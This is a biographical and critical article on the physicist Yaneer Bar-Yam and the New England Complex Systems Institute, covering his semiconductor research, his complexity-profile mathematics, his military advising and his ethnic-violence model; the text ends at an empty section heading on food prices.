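# Yaneer Bar-Yam: physicist and founder of the New England Complex Systems Institute

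## Who is Yaneer Bar-Yam, and how did he come to lead an institute for complex systems?

Yaneer Bar-Yam (born in Boston on 29 August 1959) is an American physicist who studies complex systems. Since 1997 he has led the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI), an independent non-profit research institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He first worked on the theory of semiconductors. Since then he has written two books on complex systems, advised parts of the US government, and published on subjects as different as the origin of species and the price of corn. During the COVID-19 pandemic he co-founded the World Health Network, a volunteer public-health group.

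A complex system has many interacting parts, and studying each part alone is not enough to explain their collective behaviour. In motorway traffic, for example, each driver speeds up when the gap ahead opens and brakes when it closes. On a crowded road, one driver touches the brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and some way back the cars come to a halt. The jam then moves backwards along the road, although no car is reversing, and it can last for an hour after the driver who started it has gone. Examining one car or questioning its driver would not explain the jam, because it comes from how the drivers react to one another. Bar-Yam has built his career on the premise that riots, epidemics and market panics resemble traffic jams closely enough to be studied with one family of mathematical methods.

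Much of what has been published about him comes from him or his institute. The fullest record is his own résumé, NECSI's *Curriculum Vitae*. An MIT alumni club's page, *Yaneer Bar-Yam PhD '84*, matches it on the year of his doctorate, and the World Economic Forum's short profile, *Yaneer Bar-Yam*, matches it on the degree and the presidency. These pages do little to verify the résumé. The alumni page credits him with "fundamental mathematical rigor", a phrase probably copied from the CV. His physics papers are more reliable evidence, since they appeared in dated journals with co-authors who had careers of their own.

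### From silicon to complex systems

Bar-Yam earned his bachelor's degree in physics at MIT in August 1978, the month he turned nineteen, with a thesis on a small radio interferometer and its observations of Saturn. He stayed for a doctorate under John Joannopoulos, a solid-state theorist, and finished in 1984 with a thesis on how defects move in semiconductors.

In a silicon crystal, every atom bonds to four neighbours, and the resulting lattice has a good deal of empty space. Sometimes a spare silicon atom, called a self-interstitial, lodges in one of the gaps. Chipmakers care about these spare atoms because they help to carry dopants (the foreign atoms that set a chip's electrical behaviour) away from where the manufacturer put them. To move to the next gap, a spare atom has to push its neighbours aside, which takes energy. The energy it needs to get through is the migration barrier, *E*.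 The rate of successful jumps is proportional to e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so a small error in *E* causes a large error in the predicted rate. At room temperature, lowering the barrier by a tenth of an electronvolt makes jumps about fifty times as frequent.

Bar-Yam and Joannopoulos published a calculation of that barrier in *Physical Review Letters* in 1984. In a total-energy calculation of this kind, the theorist places the spare atom at successive points along a path and works out the energy of the whole crystal at each one. The barrier is the difference between the lowest and highest energies. A companion paper the same year dealt with several paths and several charge states. Charge matters because a spare atom can gain or lose electrons, which changes how the energy varies along the path. A low-energy position in one charge state can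 be a high-energy position in another. An atom that keeps trading electrons with its surroundings can then move with very little heat, because a change of charge can leave it at a high-energy position, from which it moves to a lower one. Experimenters had already found that spare atoms in irradiated silicon move at a few degrees above absolute zero, and a mechanism of this sort was a leading explanation.

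After two postdoctoral years at MIT and a joint post at IBM and MIT (1986–87), Bar-Yam was a senior scientist at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel from 1988 to 1991. While there, he and Theodore Moustakas published a 1989 paper in *Nature* on diamond films. Under the right conditions, carbon deposited from a gas forms diamond, even though graphite is the stable form of carbon at ordinary pressure. Bar-Yam and Moustakas proposed that defects in the growing film favour diamond over graphite. NECSI's CV credits the paper with both the theory and the method for growing gem-quality diamonds from vapour, a method "currently used to grow gem diamonds". The theory was theirs, but the claim about the method is harder to accept as it stands, because laboratories in the Soviet Union and Japan had grown diamond from gas before 1989, and the CV names no producer who adopted anything specific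 from the paper.

In 1991 he became an associate professor of engineering at Boston University. The CV does not explain why he changed fields, but its list of papers shows his work moving fairly steadily from the behaviour of single atoms to the collective behaviour of many parts. Papers on superconductors come first, then papers on polymers, which he and his students simulated with cellular automata (grids of cells in which each cell updates according to its neighbours). These are followed by work on neural networks split into partly separate modules and, in 1997, a paper on how the immune system refines its antibodies.

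According to his CV, Bar-Yam began contributing to the new field in the late 1980s. His papers suggest a later start, since "complex systems" first appears in one of their titles in 1995 and nearly all the earlier ones concern materials and molecules. But his textbook *Dynamics of Complex Systems* came out in 1997 and must have taken years to write, so he probably started between the late 1980s and 1995.

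### An institute that borrows its professors

In 1996 faculty members from MIT, Harvard, Brandeis and other New England universities set up NECSI so that people studying complex systems in separate departments could work together. Bar-Yam left Boston University the following year to run it.

A group made up largely of senior Los Alamos scientists founded the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico in 1984. It had already been working on complex systems for twelve years when Bar-Yam lectured at its summer school in June 1996, on defining and measuring complexity. Bar-Yam is often credited with helping to found the field. NECSI, advertising a course for executives, calls him "one of the field's founders", while his CV says he "contributed to founding" it. Both descriptions come from him or his institute. His early textbook and long-running conference make the CV's wording defensible, but NECSI's stronger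 claim is hard to reconcile with the Santa Fe Institute's earlier start.

Both institutes are private non-profits outside any university, and both rely heavily on professors who keep their jobs elsewhere. NECSI's faculty page lists 26 current members, only three of whom, including Bar-Yam, give NECSI as an affiliation. The others include the network scientist Albert-László Barabási of Northeastern University, the physicist Mehran Kardar and the management scholar John Sterman, both of MIT, and the risk writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb. The economist Thomas Schelling and the psychologist Jerome Kagan appear among the emeritus and deceased faculty. The list is evidence that well-known people were willing to lend their names, but a small in-house team of postdoctoral researchers and students does the daily work. Bar-Yam's CV lists 23 postdocs over the years.

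The CV lists fourteen organisations that have given the institute grants. Seven belong to the armed forces or defence research: DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the research offices of the US Navy, Air Force and Army, the Army Corps of Engineers, a strategy group under the Chief of Naval Operations, and Canada's defence research agency. The others include the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health, the World Bank and the Packard Foundation. The CV doesn't give the amounts, so it is unclear how much the institute has depended on any one funder.

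NECSI also sells courses. Its two-day executive programme in 2025 was for senior managers in companies, government and non-profits, and Bar-Yam chose the material. The institute runs longer certificate courses and more technical ones as well. According to his CV, he has taught more than 2,000 graduate students, professionals and executives.

### The conference

NECSI's most visible service to other researchers has been the International Conference on Complex Systems (ICCS). It was never annual, though some accounts describe it that way. Bar-Yam's CV lists nine meetings that he chaired, in 1997, 1998, 2000, 2002, 2004, 2006, 2007, 2011 and 2018. The first four were in Nashua, New Hampshire, and the rest were in Boston or Cambridge.

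The meetings drew speakers who would seldom appear at the same conference. NECSI's *Tenth International Conference on Complex Systems (ICCS 2020)*, a page that also covers earlier conferences, lists the geneticist George Church, the economist Carmen Reinhart, the software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram and Theresa Whelan of the US Department of Defense among the plenary speakers in 2018.

A tenth conference, after the nine on the CV, ran from 27 to 31 July 2020. An April notice, *Tenth International Conference on Complex Systems* (2020), announced that it would move online because of COVID-19 and added that complexity scientists ought to help "fragment our physical contact networks". NECSI's *ICCS 2020* (2020) lists fees from $79 for students to $269 for companies, and a talent show called "Complexity's Got Talent". That year the institute gave Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute its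 Herbert A. Simon Award for lifetime contributions to the field, which suggests that the two institutes were on good terms.

No eleventh meeting seems to have followed. As of May 2026, NECSI's conference archive ended at 2020. This is weak evidence by itself, because the 2020 entry still listed the speakers as "TBA" six years after the meeting, but there is no other evidence of a later one.

The conference proceedings appeared under the title *Unifying Themes in Complex Systems*. Some volumes were very slow to come out, with papers from the 2002 meeting published in 2008 and those from 2004 in 2011. The last volume, *Unifying themes in complex systems X* (2021), came out within about a year of its conference. Its eight editors included Braha, de Aguiar and Bar-Yam.

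### Collaborators and students

Bar-Yam rarely publishes alone, and the range of his subjects owes a lot to his collaborators. Readers can see who did what in NECSI's *Research Archive*.

One group of Bar-Yam's collaborators was mainly interested in evolution. Hiroki Sayama, a postdoc who is now a professor at Binghamton University, worked with him on the limits of the "gene-centred" view, in which each gene competes on its own average merits. They argued that averages mislead when a population is spread out and neighbours mostly breed with neighbours. Erik Rauch, his doctoral student, studied how genetic diversity is distributed within a species (the two published on this in *Nature* in 2004), and then how predators and prey, or diseases and hosts, fare when some of them can travel long distances. The work on long-distance travel later influenced Bar-Yam's views on epidemics. Bar-Yam and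 Marcus de Aguiar, a Brazilian physicist, modelled how new species can form without a mountain range or a sea to keep populations apart. Their best-known paper on this, written with three others, appeared in *Nature* in 2009.

Bar-Yam studied networks with Dan Braha, of the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, and Irving Epstein, a chemist at Brandeis. Braha and Bar-Yam mapped who passes information to whom in large engineering projects. In "From centrality to temporary fame", they found that the hubs of communication networks change from day to day, so a person at the centre on Monday may be marginal by Thursday. Epstein and Bar-Yam worked on how networks respond to outside disturbance, and on designs that stay connected when parts fail. Ali Minai contributed mostly as an editor, co-editing most of the conference proceedings and, with Braha and Bar-Yam, a 2006 book on engineered systems.

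Bar-Yam's later collaborators studied society. Alfredo Morales, first a student and later on NECSI's staff, used records of online communication to study how the United States divides into social clusters and how segregated cities are. Alexander Siegenfeld was a doctoral student in physics at MIT when he and Bar-Yam published "Negative representation and instability in democratic elections" in *Nature Physics* in January 2020. Negative representation occurs when voters' opinions shift one way and the election result shifts the other. It can happen when voters stay home because the party nearer to their views has moved too far from them. Siegenfeld also co-wrote an introduction to complex systems and several papers on COVID-19 with Bar-Yam.

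### Can one curve predict when a customer will leave?

In January 2025, Hedayatifar, Morales and colleagues set out to show, in *Predicting System Dynamics of Universal Growth Patterns in Complex Systems*, that a single S-shaped curve describes how very different things grow and stop growing. The paper is a fair example of how the group works now and of what critics most often complain about. Nine of the eleven authors listed NECSI as an affiliation. Morales died while the paper was being prepared, and his co-authors dedicated it to him.

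Their main data came from a medium-sized American manufacturer: every order from 6,065 customers between November 1999 and September 2017. Some had ordered once and some more than 10,000 times. The second set consisted of 228 federal and state bills on PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, from which the team drew about 3,100 terms and tracked how often each occurred. For each customer or term they added up the activity month by month and fitted the running total *y* to a sigmoid:

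*y*(*t*) = *A* / (1 + e^(−*m*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *A* is the total the customer will eventually reach, *t*₀ is when growth starts to slow, and *m* sets how steep the curve is. Short histories are hard to fit, so the team put a hundred months of zeros in front of each one and rescaled the time and the running total to lie between 0 and 1. A fitted *A* above 1 means the customer will order more, while a value of 1 or below means the customer has finished or is about to. The fit can be repeated every year, and once *t*₀ and *m* stop changing, the customer's ordering has passed its peak.

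The team also looked at all the customers together. The number who had placed at least *J* orders falls as a power of *J*, slowly at first and then faster. Doubling *J* reduces that number by about 29% among smaller customers and about 62% among the largest. After rescaling, the curves for different spans of years matched, which is a large part of what "universal" meant in the title.

To test the forecasts, Hedayatifar and colleagues used the curve to predict, from earlier years' orders, when the 364 customers who left in 2009 would leave. Predictions based on only a few years of orders were about eight years too early. With orders through 2008, 56% of the predictions fell within a year of the true date, and with orders through 2009, 82% did. The share within two years of the true date was 58% with orders through 2007 and 74% with orders through 2008.

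Those figures are less impressive than they sound, because the team chose only customers who left in 2009. Predicting "next year" for each of them in 2008 would have been 100% accurate. And since the sample has no customers who stayed, it cannot show how often the curve classifies a customer as lost who later comes back, which is the mistake a sales manager would most want to know about. The team acknowledges that the curve tends to predict departure too early for small, long-standing customers and to overrate some large, fast-growing ones.

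Ivo Velitchkov objected to the whole aim of prediction. A February blog post with the same title as the preprint, *Predicting System Dynamics of Universal Growth Patterns in Complex Systems* (2025), reproduces his comment that "Science is in the business of explanation, not prediction", and that complexity scientists should know this better than any other scientists. This is too strong as a general rule. Astronomers predict eclipses, and a manufacturer with a wavering customer has good reason to want a forecast.

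The blogger's own two doubts are more serious. The first is that the argument is circular. The authors say the model suits any system whose members start, speed up, slow down and stop, but a running total of anything that behaves that way will be S-shaped more or less by definition. The preprint reports that the sigmoid fits better than a straight line, but that is a weak comparison here. The second doubt is that the model leaves out external causes, such as the state of the economy. This matters for the chosen year, 2009, because the American recession ended only that June, and some of those 364 customers may have left for reasons that a curve fitted to their past orders could not capture. The preprint's supplement gives another example. After 2013 the pattern among the largest customers changed, which the authors attribute mainly to operational changes.

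*Scientific Reports* published a more guarded version later in the year, *Predicting system dynamics of pervasive growth patterns in complex systems* (Hedayatifar, Morales and colleagues, 2025). In it, "universal" has become "pervasive", S-shaped paths now "frequently emerge", and the abstract no longer mentions forecasts "months to years ahead of time". It still says that the method can predict an entity's final state well in advance. In advertising its 2025 executive course, NECSI told managers without qualification that complex systems science "allows us to accurately predict real-world events".

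## What do his two books argue, and how does he measure complexity?

The hope behind the customer study, that the same mathematics can apply to many unrelated subjects, goes back to Bar-Yam's first book. *Dynamics of Complex Systems* (1997) is a graduate textbook of nearly 850 pages that grew out of a course he taught at Boston University and MIT. In the preface he wrote that complex systems rest on "universal principles" that apply from particle physics to the economics of societies. He listed typical features of a complex system rather than giving a short definition. It has more than a few interacting parts, but not so many that it becomes a uniform material, which thermodynamics already describes. It usually also has a purpose, in the sense that an observer can name its function.

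The first chapter takes up a third of the book and covers the tools: chaos, probability, statistical mechanics, cellular automata, information theory, computation and the mathematics of scaling. Eight chapters of applications follow. Two are on neural networks and two are on how proteins fold. Folding is a puzzle because a long chain of molecules quickly finds its working shape among an enormous number of possible ones. The next chapter is on evolution, and the one after it is on how embryos develop, with a long section on the patterns on animals' coats. The last two are on human civilization.

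In those last chapters Bar-Yam asks whether civilization is more like a material or an organism. His test is whether someone could change one part without affecting the rest. He writes that history suggests they could not, and concludes that civilization is an organism. This conclusion is hasty, because the test only shows that the parts depend on one another. The cars in a traffic jam do too, and nobody thinks a jam is alive or has a purpose. He was more careful about forecasting. "Our ability to predict the collective behavior of human civilization is limited," he wrote, which is much more modest than NECSI's later advertising.

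William Sulis gave the book a three-page review in *Nonlinear Dynamics, Psychology, and Life Sciences* (1999), and it is still in print. NECSI also offers the text free online, where Bar-Yam recommends starting with the chapters on neural networks and civilization. The book is now dated in that it has no chapter on modern network science, which became one of the field's busiest areas. It came out a year before the paper on "small-world" networks that started that work. Bar-Yam's choice of problems also partly reflects his own research, which had included polymers and neural networks.

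The neural-network chapters are his main work on artificial intelligence. They cover networks split into sections with relatively few links between them, a kind of network he patented in 1997. In *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (2019), he and Siegenfeld cite the chapters as showing that a network does better when its divisions match those of its surroundings. In February 2018 he was one of four featured presenters of NECSI's *AI and Beyond* (2018), a week-long course for managers that covered which tasks to automate, which to support with AI and which to leave to people. Two other instructors teach NECSI's later course on AI and emotional intelligence, *EQ-AI 2401*.

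### Counting shared information

Bar-Yam needed a measure of complexity to say what kind of system civilization is. The obvious measure, the length of the shortest full description of a system, oddly makes a gas more complex than a human made of the same molecules, because the gas molecules could be almost anywhere and the description has to list them all. Seen from across a room, though, the gas can be described by just its temperature and pressure, while the human still needs a long description.

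Bar-Yam measures complexity at every scale, where scale means the number of parts that act together, and plots the result as a curve called the complexity profile. His 2002 article *Complexity Rising* defines this as the information needed to describe a system at each level of detail. In the more exact version, *C*(*k*) is the information, in bits, in behaviour that at least *k* parts share.

For example, reporting the results of *N* independent fair coin tosses takes *N* bits, so *C*(1) = *N*. No coin gives any information about another, so *C*(*k*) is zero at every higher scale. If the coins always match, one bit describes them all, and all *N* coins share it, so *C*(*k*) = 1 at every scale from 1 to *N*. In both cases, the values of *C*(*k*) add up to *N*.

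This is an instance of a general rule, usually called the sum rule:

*C*(1) + *C*(2) + … + *C*(*N*) = *H*(*x*₁) + *H*(*x*₂) + … + *H*(*x*ₙ)

Here *H*(*x*ᵢ) is the information needed to describe part *i* by itself, and the right-hand side sums over all *N* parts. The two sides are equal because a bit that three parts share is counted three times on each side. It counts towards *C*(1), *C*(2) and *C*(3) on the left, and once for each of the three parts on the right. Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2014) proved the rule for a broad class of information measures in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*.

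Bar-Yam draws from it a trade-off between variety and coordination. If a factory's workers all join one assembly line, they can turn out thousands of identical cars but can no longer make different things. The exact trade-off holds only while the parts, and what each can do, stay fixed. New machinery raises the total, and two workers who start talking to each other may raise it too, because speech is a behaviour neither had before.

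A less obliging example has three coins that always show an even number of heads. The possible results are two heads and a tail, in any of three orders, or three tails. Any two of the coins are independent, yet together they fix the third. One coin therefore carries 1 bit, any pair carries 2, and all three together still carry only 2. Let *S*₁ be the sum of the information in the three coins taken singly (3 bits), *S*₂ the same sum for the three possible pairs (6 bits), and *S*₃ the information in all three together (2 bits). The profile is then:

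*C*(1) = *S*₃ = 2

*C*(2) = *S*₂ − 2*S*₃ = 6 − 4 = 2

*C*(3) = *S*₁ − *S*₂ + *S*₃ = 3 − 6 + 2 = −1

| Three coins | *C*(1) | *C*(2) | *C*(3) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Two always match, one independent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| All always match | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Always an even number of heads | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The minus one bit shared by the three coins *a*, *b* and *c* corrects an overcount. Coins *a* and *b* are independent, but once *c* is known, each determines the other. The same is true of every pair, so each pair shares one bit given the remaining coin. The three pairs add up to three bits, one more than the whole system contains. Allen and colleagues add that nobody can describe the negative quantity by itself, because the description would contain less than no information. It is included only implicitly, in a description of the rest of the system.

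The arithmetic is correct, but the result conflicts with the plain reading of the curve. The even-heads rule constrains all three coins together, and a measure at scale 3 should pick up that kind of collective behaviour. Yet *C*(3) is lower than it is for independent coins.

The 2014 paper introduced a second curve, the marginal utility of information, which has no negative values. It is based on describing the system with a limited number of bits, where each bit counts once for every part it describes. The curve shows how much each extra bit can add to the total. If the three coins always match, the first bit adds 3 and there is nothing left to describe. If they are independent, each of three bits adds 1. For the even-heads coins, each of two bits adds 1.5, which sensibly puts them between the other two cases.

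The full calculation also grows rapidly with the number of parts because it covers every possible combination of them, seven for three parts and more than a billion for thirty. Approximations exist, but computing the exact profile of a city this way is impractical.

### When a system is complex enough

Bar-Yam wanted to use the profile to tell whether an organisation can cope with its surroundings. He started from the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. Under this law, a system with ten responses will fail if its surroundings can present a hundred situations that each need a different response. In Bar-Yam's multiscale version, a system must be at least as complex as the demands on it at every scale. A ministry that sets one school curriculum for a whole country cannot suit towns with different needs. Towns that each set their own foreign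 trade policy have the opposite problem, because trade policy requires them to act together. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success, since a system with enough responses may still choose the wrong ones.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022) acknowledge in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* that Bar-Yam and his colleagues applied this law for years without a measure for which it was generally true. For the older profile, the law had been proved only for systems made of independent blocks whose members all behave identically.

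The even-heads coins show how the law can be wrong. Suppose the surroundings require independent responses from two parts and nothing from a third. Two independent coins meet that requirement. They still meet it when a third coin is added that keeps the number of heads even, because they respond just as before. But the third coin lowers *C*(3) from 0 to −1, below the 0 that the surroundings require, so the law incorrectly predicts that the system will fail.

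Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam avoided negative values by defining the profile through repeated cuts. They start with the whole system, whose total information is *C*(1), cut it into two pieces, then cut one of those, and continue until every part stands alone. *C*(2) is the information shared by the first two pieces, *C*(3) is the information shared by the two pieces made by the second cut, and so on. None of these values can be negative, because two pieces can't share a negative amount of information. A system of *N* parts needs only *N* − 1 cuts. They proved that profiles of this kind obey both the sum rule and the multiscale law.

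The drawback is that the profile depends on where the cuts go. For four coins in two matching pairs, a first cut that splits both pairs gives the profile 2, 2, 0, 0, while one that keeps each pair whole gives 2, 0, 1, 1. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam advise cutting through parts that duplicate one another, but they don't regard any scheme as the correct one. A single profile also can't distinguish every system that the old one could. The even-heads coins now give 2, 1, 0, which is also the natural result for two matching coins and an independent coin.

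The law holds for every way of dividing an organisation, provided the analyst divides its surroundings in the same way. Whichever division the analyst chooses, a single shortfall proves that the organisation does not match its surroundings, although no number of good results can prove that it does.

### Why hierarchies and grand plans fail

Bar-Yam wrote *Making Things Work* for general readers, and NECSI's own press published it (his CV gives both 2004 and 2005 as the date). In the book, he applies the multiscale idea to war, health care, education, international development, ethnic violence and engineering. He usually traces the problems to an organisation built for one scale taking on work at another. For example, a large top-down organisation can deliver the same vaccine to millions of people but is much less suited to managing individual patients, who each need something different.

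His best-known argument from the book is that a pure hierarchy fails once its collective task demands more than the person at the top can handle, however able the staff below are. People in such a hierarchy have no links sideways, so any decision that coordinates two branches has to pass through someone above both, and decisions that coordinate everyone must pass through the top. In an interview on NECSI's website, Bar-Yam blames this failure on the fact that "individuals have a limited degree of complexity that they can cope with".

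The limit applies to what the organisation does as a whole. A firm whose branches run themselves can do far more varied things than its director could follow, as long as those things don't need coordinating. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam illustrate this with a leader, two deputies and four subordinates, each able to carry three units of information. If everyone copies the leader, complexity is 3 at every scale up to 7. If the lower ranks have some autonomy, complexity rises at small scales and falls at large ones, but the total across scales stays at 21.

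Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's main example of failure is the command economy, and it is a fair one, since no planning office could work out what everyone in a country needed. The argument is less decisive for ordinary companies and governments. Their managers talk across departments, their leaders have staffs and computers, and a leader can set a rule without following each case it governs. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam do allow for sideways links, and they refer to the group at the top as well as the individual. The limit still exists with those allowances, but it is hard to locate because nobody has measured how many bits of information a chief executive can handle.

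Bar-Yam extended the argument to engineering. In *Complex engineered systems*, Minai, Braha and Bar-Yam (2006) wrote that most of the growth in the complexity of human life is recent and that technology has driven it. The planners of a very large system therefore face the same limit as the head of a hierarchy. If a system has ten possible actions and its surroundings have ten possible conditions, there are 3,628,800 ways to match them one to one, and a real project has far more. His standard example of failure is the Federal Aviation Administration's attempt to replace America's air traffic control system all at once, which cost billions of dollars before the agency abandoned most of it in 1994.

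He proposed that engineers copy evolution by making many small changes to a working system, running old and new versions side by side, and letting what works spread. He took the idea to the US Navy in a 2002 report on FORCEnet, its plan to network ships, sensors and weapons. Much of this is good sense, and software companies now routinely work this way. The approach suits systems in which a failed trial does little harm and a half-finished change is usable, so it would not suit a bridge. Government auditors blamed the aviation project's troubles on poor oversight of the contractor and changing requirements, so the project is not clear evidence that the task was beyond any planner.

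### The Navy and the coast

The Navy's interest had begun earlier. In 1998 the Strategic Studies Group, which develops new concepts for the Chief of Naval Operations, the head of the Navy, began studying warfare near coasts. From January 2000 it invited Bar-Yam to lecture. In *Multiscale representation phase I* (2001), he questioned the popular belief that connecting forces into a network necessarily improves them. The study of coastal warfare, *Complexity of military conflict*, followed in April 2003.

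On the open sea, a fleet fights at large scale, with thousands of people and many weapons acting together and little for an enemy to hide behind. A coast has inlets, mines, small boats, buildings and civilians, and it presents many small threats that each need a different response. By the multiscale law, a force there needs many small units that can act independently. By the sum rule, a fleet organised to act as one has given up some of that independence. Bar-Yam concluded that the Navy could not simply add coastal fighting to its normal operations, but had to work out what organisation and technology this kind of fighting required. He pointed to the Marines, who already organise and train differently.

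His evidence was historical, mainly Vietnam and Afghanistan, where guerrillas held out against much larger armies. These cases fit his theory, but he knew how they had ended before he analysed them, and both have rival explanations, such as foreign supplies and fading political support at home. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam also write that jungle and mountains favour the force with more variety at small scales, while open ground favours the one with more at large scales, so almost any result will fit the theory unless someone measures the forces and the terrain beforehand.

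Bar-Yam did not measure them. The preface to the 2003 report says a more formal and quantitative application is possible but "not undertaken here". Sixteen years later, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam conceded that none of the profiles in their own examples, including those of armies, had been precisely calculated, but argued that rough comparisons are enough when the mismatch is large. That is reasonable if an analyst can see the mismatch before the fighting starts. The report appeared less than two weeks after Baghdad fell, and the army that had won so quickly then spent years struggling with insurgents in Iraqi towns. This fits Bar-Yam's distinction very well, although the report was about coastal warfare and did not forecast what would happen in Iraq.

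The Navy group seems to have valued his advice. Stacey and Bar-Yam (2013) write in *Principles of Security* that his lectures informed the group's reports, and according to NECSI's CV, the group's director gave him a commemorative coin in both 2010 and 2013. Neither fact shows that the fleet changed how it fights near a coast.

Norman and Bar-Yam (2016) later added a biological comparison to the same method. *Special Operations Forces* likens conventional armies to the nerves and muscles, which move the whole body at once, and special forces to the immune system, whose cells act locally without orders from the brain. "The immune system cannot catch a baseball," they wrote, and muscles cannot kill a bacterium without destroying healthy tissue. They concluded from this that special forces need training in local language and culture, a long-term presence, and freedom to decide on the spot to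 do their job.

Those conditions follow from the multiscale law without any biology. The comparison with the immune system adds the assumption that soldiers belong to the community they protect. An immune cell dies with its body, but foreign soldiers can leave a village and go home. The villagers also may not agree on which of their neighbours are a threat.

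## How well did his work on ethnic violence, food prices and markets hold up?

The CV that NECSI publishes for Bar-Yam lists nine "non-appointment" advisory roles, including one with the Navy's strategy group. The term presumably means that he held no government post.

| Whom he advised | Dates | Subject, where the CV gives one |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Studies Group, US Navy | 2000–2017 | Changing how forces are organised |
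| Strategy office, Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 2005–2008 | Preventive services, hospital infections |
| Barney Frank, chairman of the House Financial Services Committee | 2007–2011 | Market regulation, the financial crisis |
| Congressman Michael Capuano | 2009 | Roundtable on the financial crisis |
| Action group of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2012–2013 | Social unrest, Egypt and Syria |
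| White House National Security Council | 2013–2016 | Global strategy, Ebola |
| "National Counterterrorism Council" | 2015–2018 | Global strategy |
| Congressman Joe Kennedy III | 2017–2019 | None given |
| Civilian Corona Cabinet, Israel | 2020 | COVID-19 |

The dates 2007–2011 are those of Frank's chairmanship, while the earliest work on the financial crisis in the CV dates from October 2008. The "Council" is probably the National Counterterrorism Center. It's also unclear from the CV how often he met these people or what they did with his advice. The firmest outside record is from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets and isn't on the list. Its staff filed a memorandum of a meeting with him in February 2010.

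His published work on ethnic violence, food prices and markets is easier to judge than his advice, because other people can check its numbers.

### Ethnic violence on a map

In *Global pattern formation and ethnic/cultural violence*, published in *Science* in 2007, Lim, Metzler and Bar-Yam tried to predict where people would fight from a map of where each group lived. They reasoned that in a well-mixed town no group is big enough to treat the streets and squares as its own, and that groups with large separate territories seldom interfere with each other. They expected violence between these extremes, where a group is big enough to impose its customs on public places but outsiders still pass through and ignore those customs.

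The team put census figures on a grid. To allow for migration after the census, they simulated people moving towards their own group, which makes patches grow much as droplets of oil merge in water. They then used a filter to find islands and peninsulas of one group surrounded by others. In a simplified version, the filter takes a group's share of the population inside a disc and subtracts its share in the ring around the disc. If a cluster of villages is 90% Croat and the ring is 10% Croat, the score is 0.8. The score is zero in an evenly mixed district, and also deep inside a large Croat region, where both shares are close to 100%. The team predicted violence in places that scored above a cut-off. Of the model's settings, only the disc's diameter has much effect on the predictions.

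iRevolutions' *Crisis Mapping and Agent Based Models* (2009) gives the results. The predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with reported violence in the former Yugoslavia and 0.98 in India. Any diameter from 18 to 60 km worked about equally well in Yugoslavia, while the range for India extended up to 100 km.

Those correlations are remarkably high for social science, but the team was matching violence that had already happened, and it chose the diameter by comparing its predictions with the reports. The method of comparison also makes high correlations easier to get. For every point on the map, the team compared the distance to the nearest predicted trouble spot with the distance to the nearest reported violence. Neighbouring points have nearly the same distances, so predictions that were 20 km off everywhere would still score well. A fairer test would measure how much better the filter does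 than a crude rule, such as expecting violence wherever there are large minorities.

In *Promises and Pitfalls in the Spatial Prediction of Ethnic Violence*, the political scientists Weidmann and Toft (2010) argued that the study had tested its model against an inadequate null hypothesis. They also objected to its selection of groups and regions and to its unit of analysis. Their most damaging finding was that the model did not generalize from one country to another, since for a new country there is no record of violence from which to choose the diameter.

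*Advanced Mathematical Science of Ethnic Violence* (2010), a reply in the same issue, reported that further tests confirmed the original result. It added that Weidmann and Toft accept that homogeneous populations are not prone to violence. That is true but gives the model little support, because many theories of ethnic conflict imply the same thing. The model's distinctive claim is about a critical size, which the different ranges for Yugoslavia and India leave only loosely defined.

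Violence can also change where ethnic groups live. Timothy Gulden, a political scientist, told Science News for *The Essence of Group Conflict* that Iraqis had lived together fairly peaceably until the fighting started, and that districts then tipped towards one sect or the other. This is mostly not a problem for the Yugoslav test, because the census came before the war.

The practical advice was either to mix groups thoroughly or to draw clear boundaries between them. The team's example of mixing was Singapore, where 84% of residents lived in public housing with ethnic quotas, though Bar-Yam conceded that most people elsewhere would reject that degree of control. In *Predicting ethnic violence*, Yong (2009) reports that Lim did not intend the model to recommend particular policies and thought that clumsy separation or integration could itself cause violence.

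Rutherford, Harmon and colleagues (2011), in *Good Fences*, then tried the model on a peaceful country, Switzerland. Bar-Yam was one of the authors, and *PLoS ONE* published the final version in 2014. They treated mountains, lakes and political borders as screens, so that people on the far side of one did not count. Using the 2000 census and a diameter of 24 km, they got these scores for the most violence-prone place in the country:

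| Groups | Boundaries included | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | None | 0.48 |
| Languages | Mountains and lakes | 0.30 |
| Religions | None | 0.57 |
| Religions | Cantons | 0.42 |
| Religions | Cantons, and districts within Graubünden | 0.20 |

The 0.30 was in the north-west of the canton of Bern, beside the Jura mountains. This is the one part of modern Switzerland where a quarrel over language led to arson and bombings, and in 1978 the Swiss created the canton of Jura to settle it. The match is striking, but it is only one case, and Rutherford and colleagues took their threshold for violence, about 0.3, partly from the same place. They also chose mountains as the boundaries between language groups and cantons as the boundaries between religious groups partly on the basis of "initial analyses". Cantonal borders did not stop seven Catholic cantons from fighting the rest in the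 civil war of 1847. They exclude wars between states, which may cover that case, since the cantons were close to being states at the time.

Their second analysis of Yugoslavia is better evidence, because it compares the model with and without borders. When they added Slovenia and Macedonia to the map, the correlation was 0.72 without political borders and 0.85 with them. Without borders, the model wrongly predicted violence along Slovenia's border with Croatia and Macedonia's with Serbia and Kosovo. Adding borders corrected these predictions, but the correction for Macedonia held only until 2001, when Albanian insurgents fought the Macedonian army for months, starting in a village on the Kosovo border.

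### Do food prices start revolutions?

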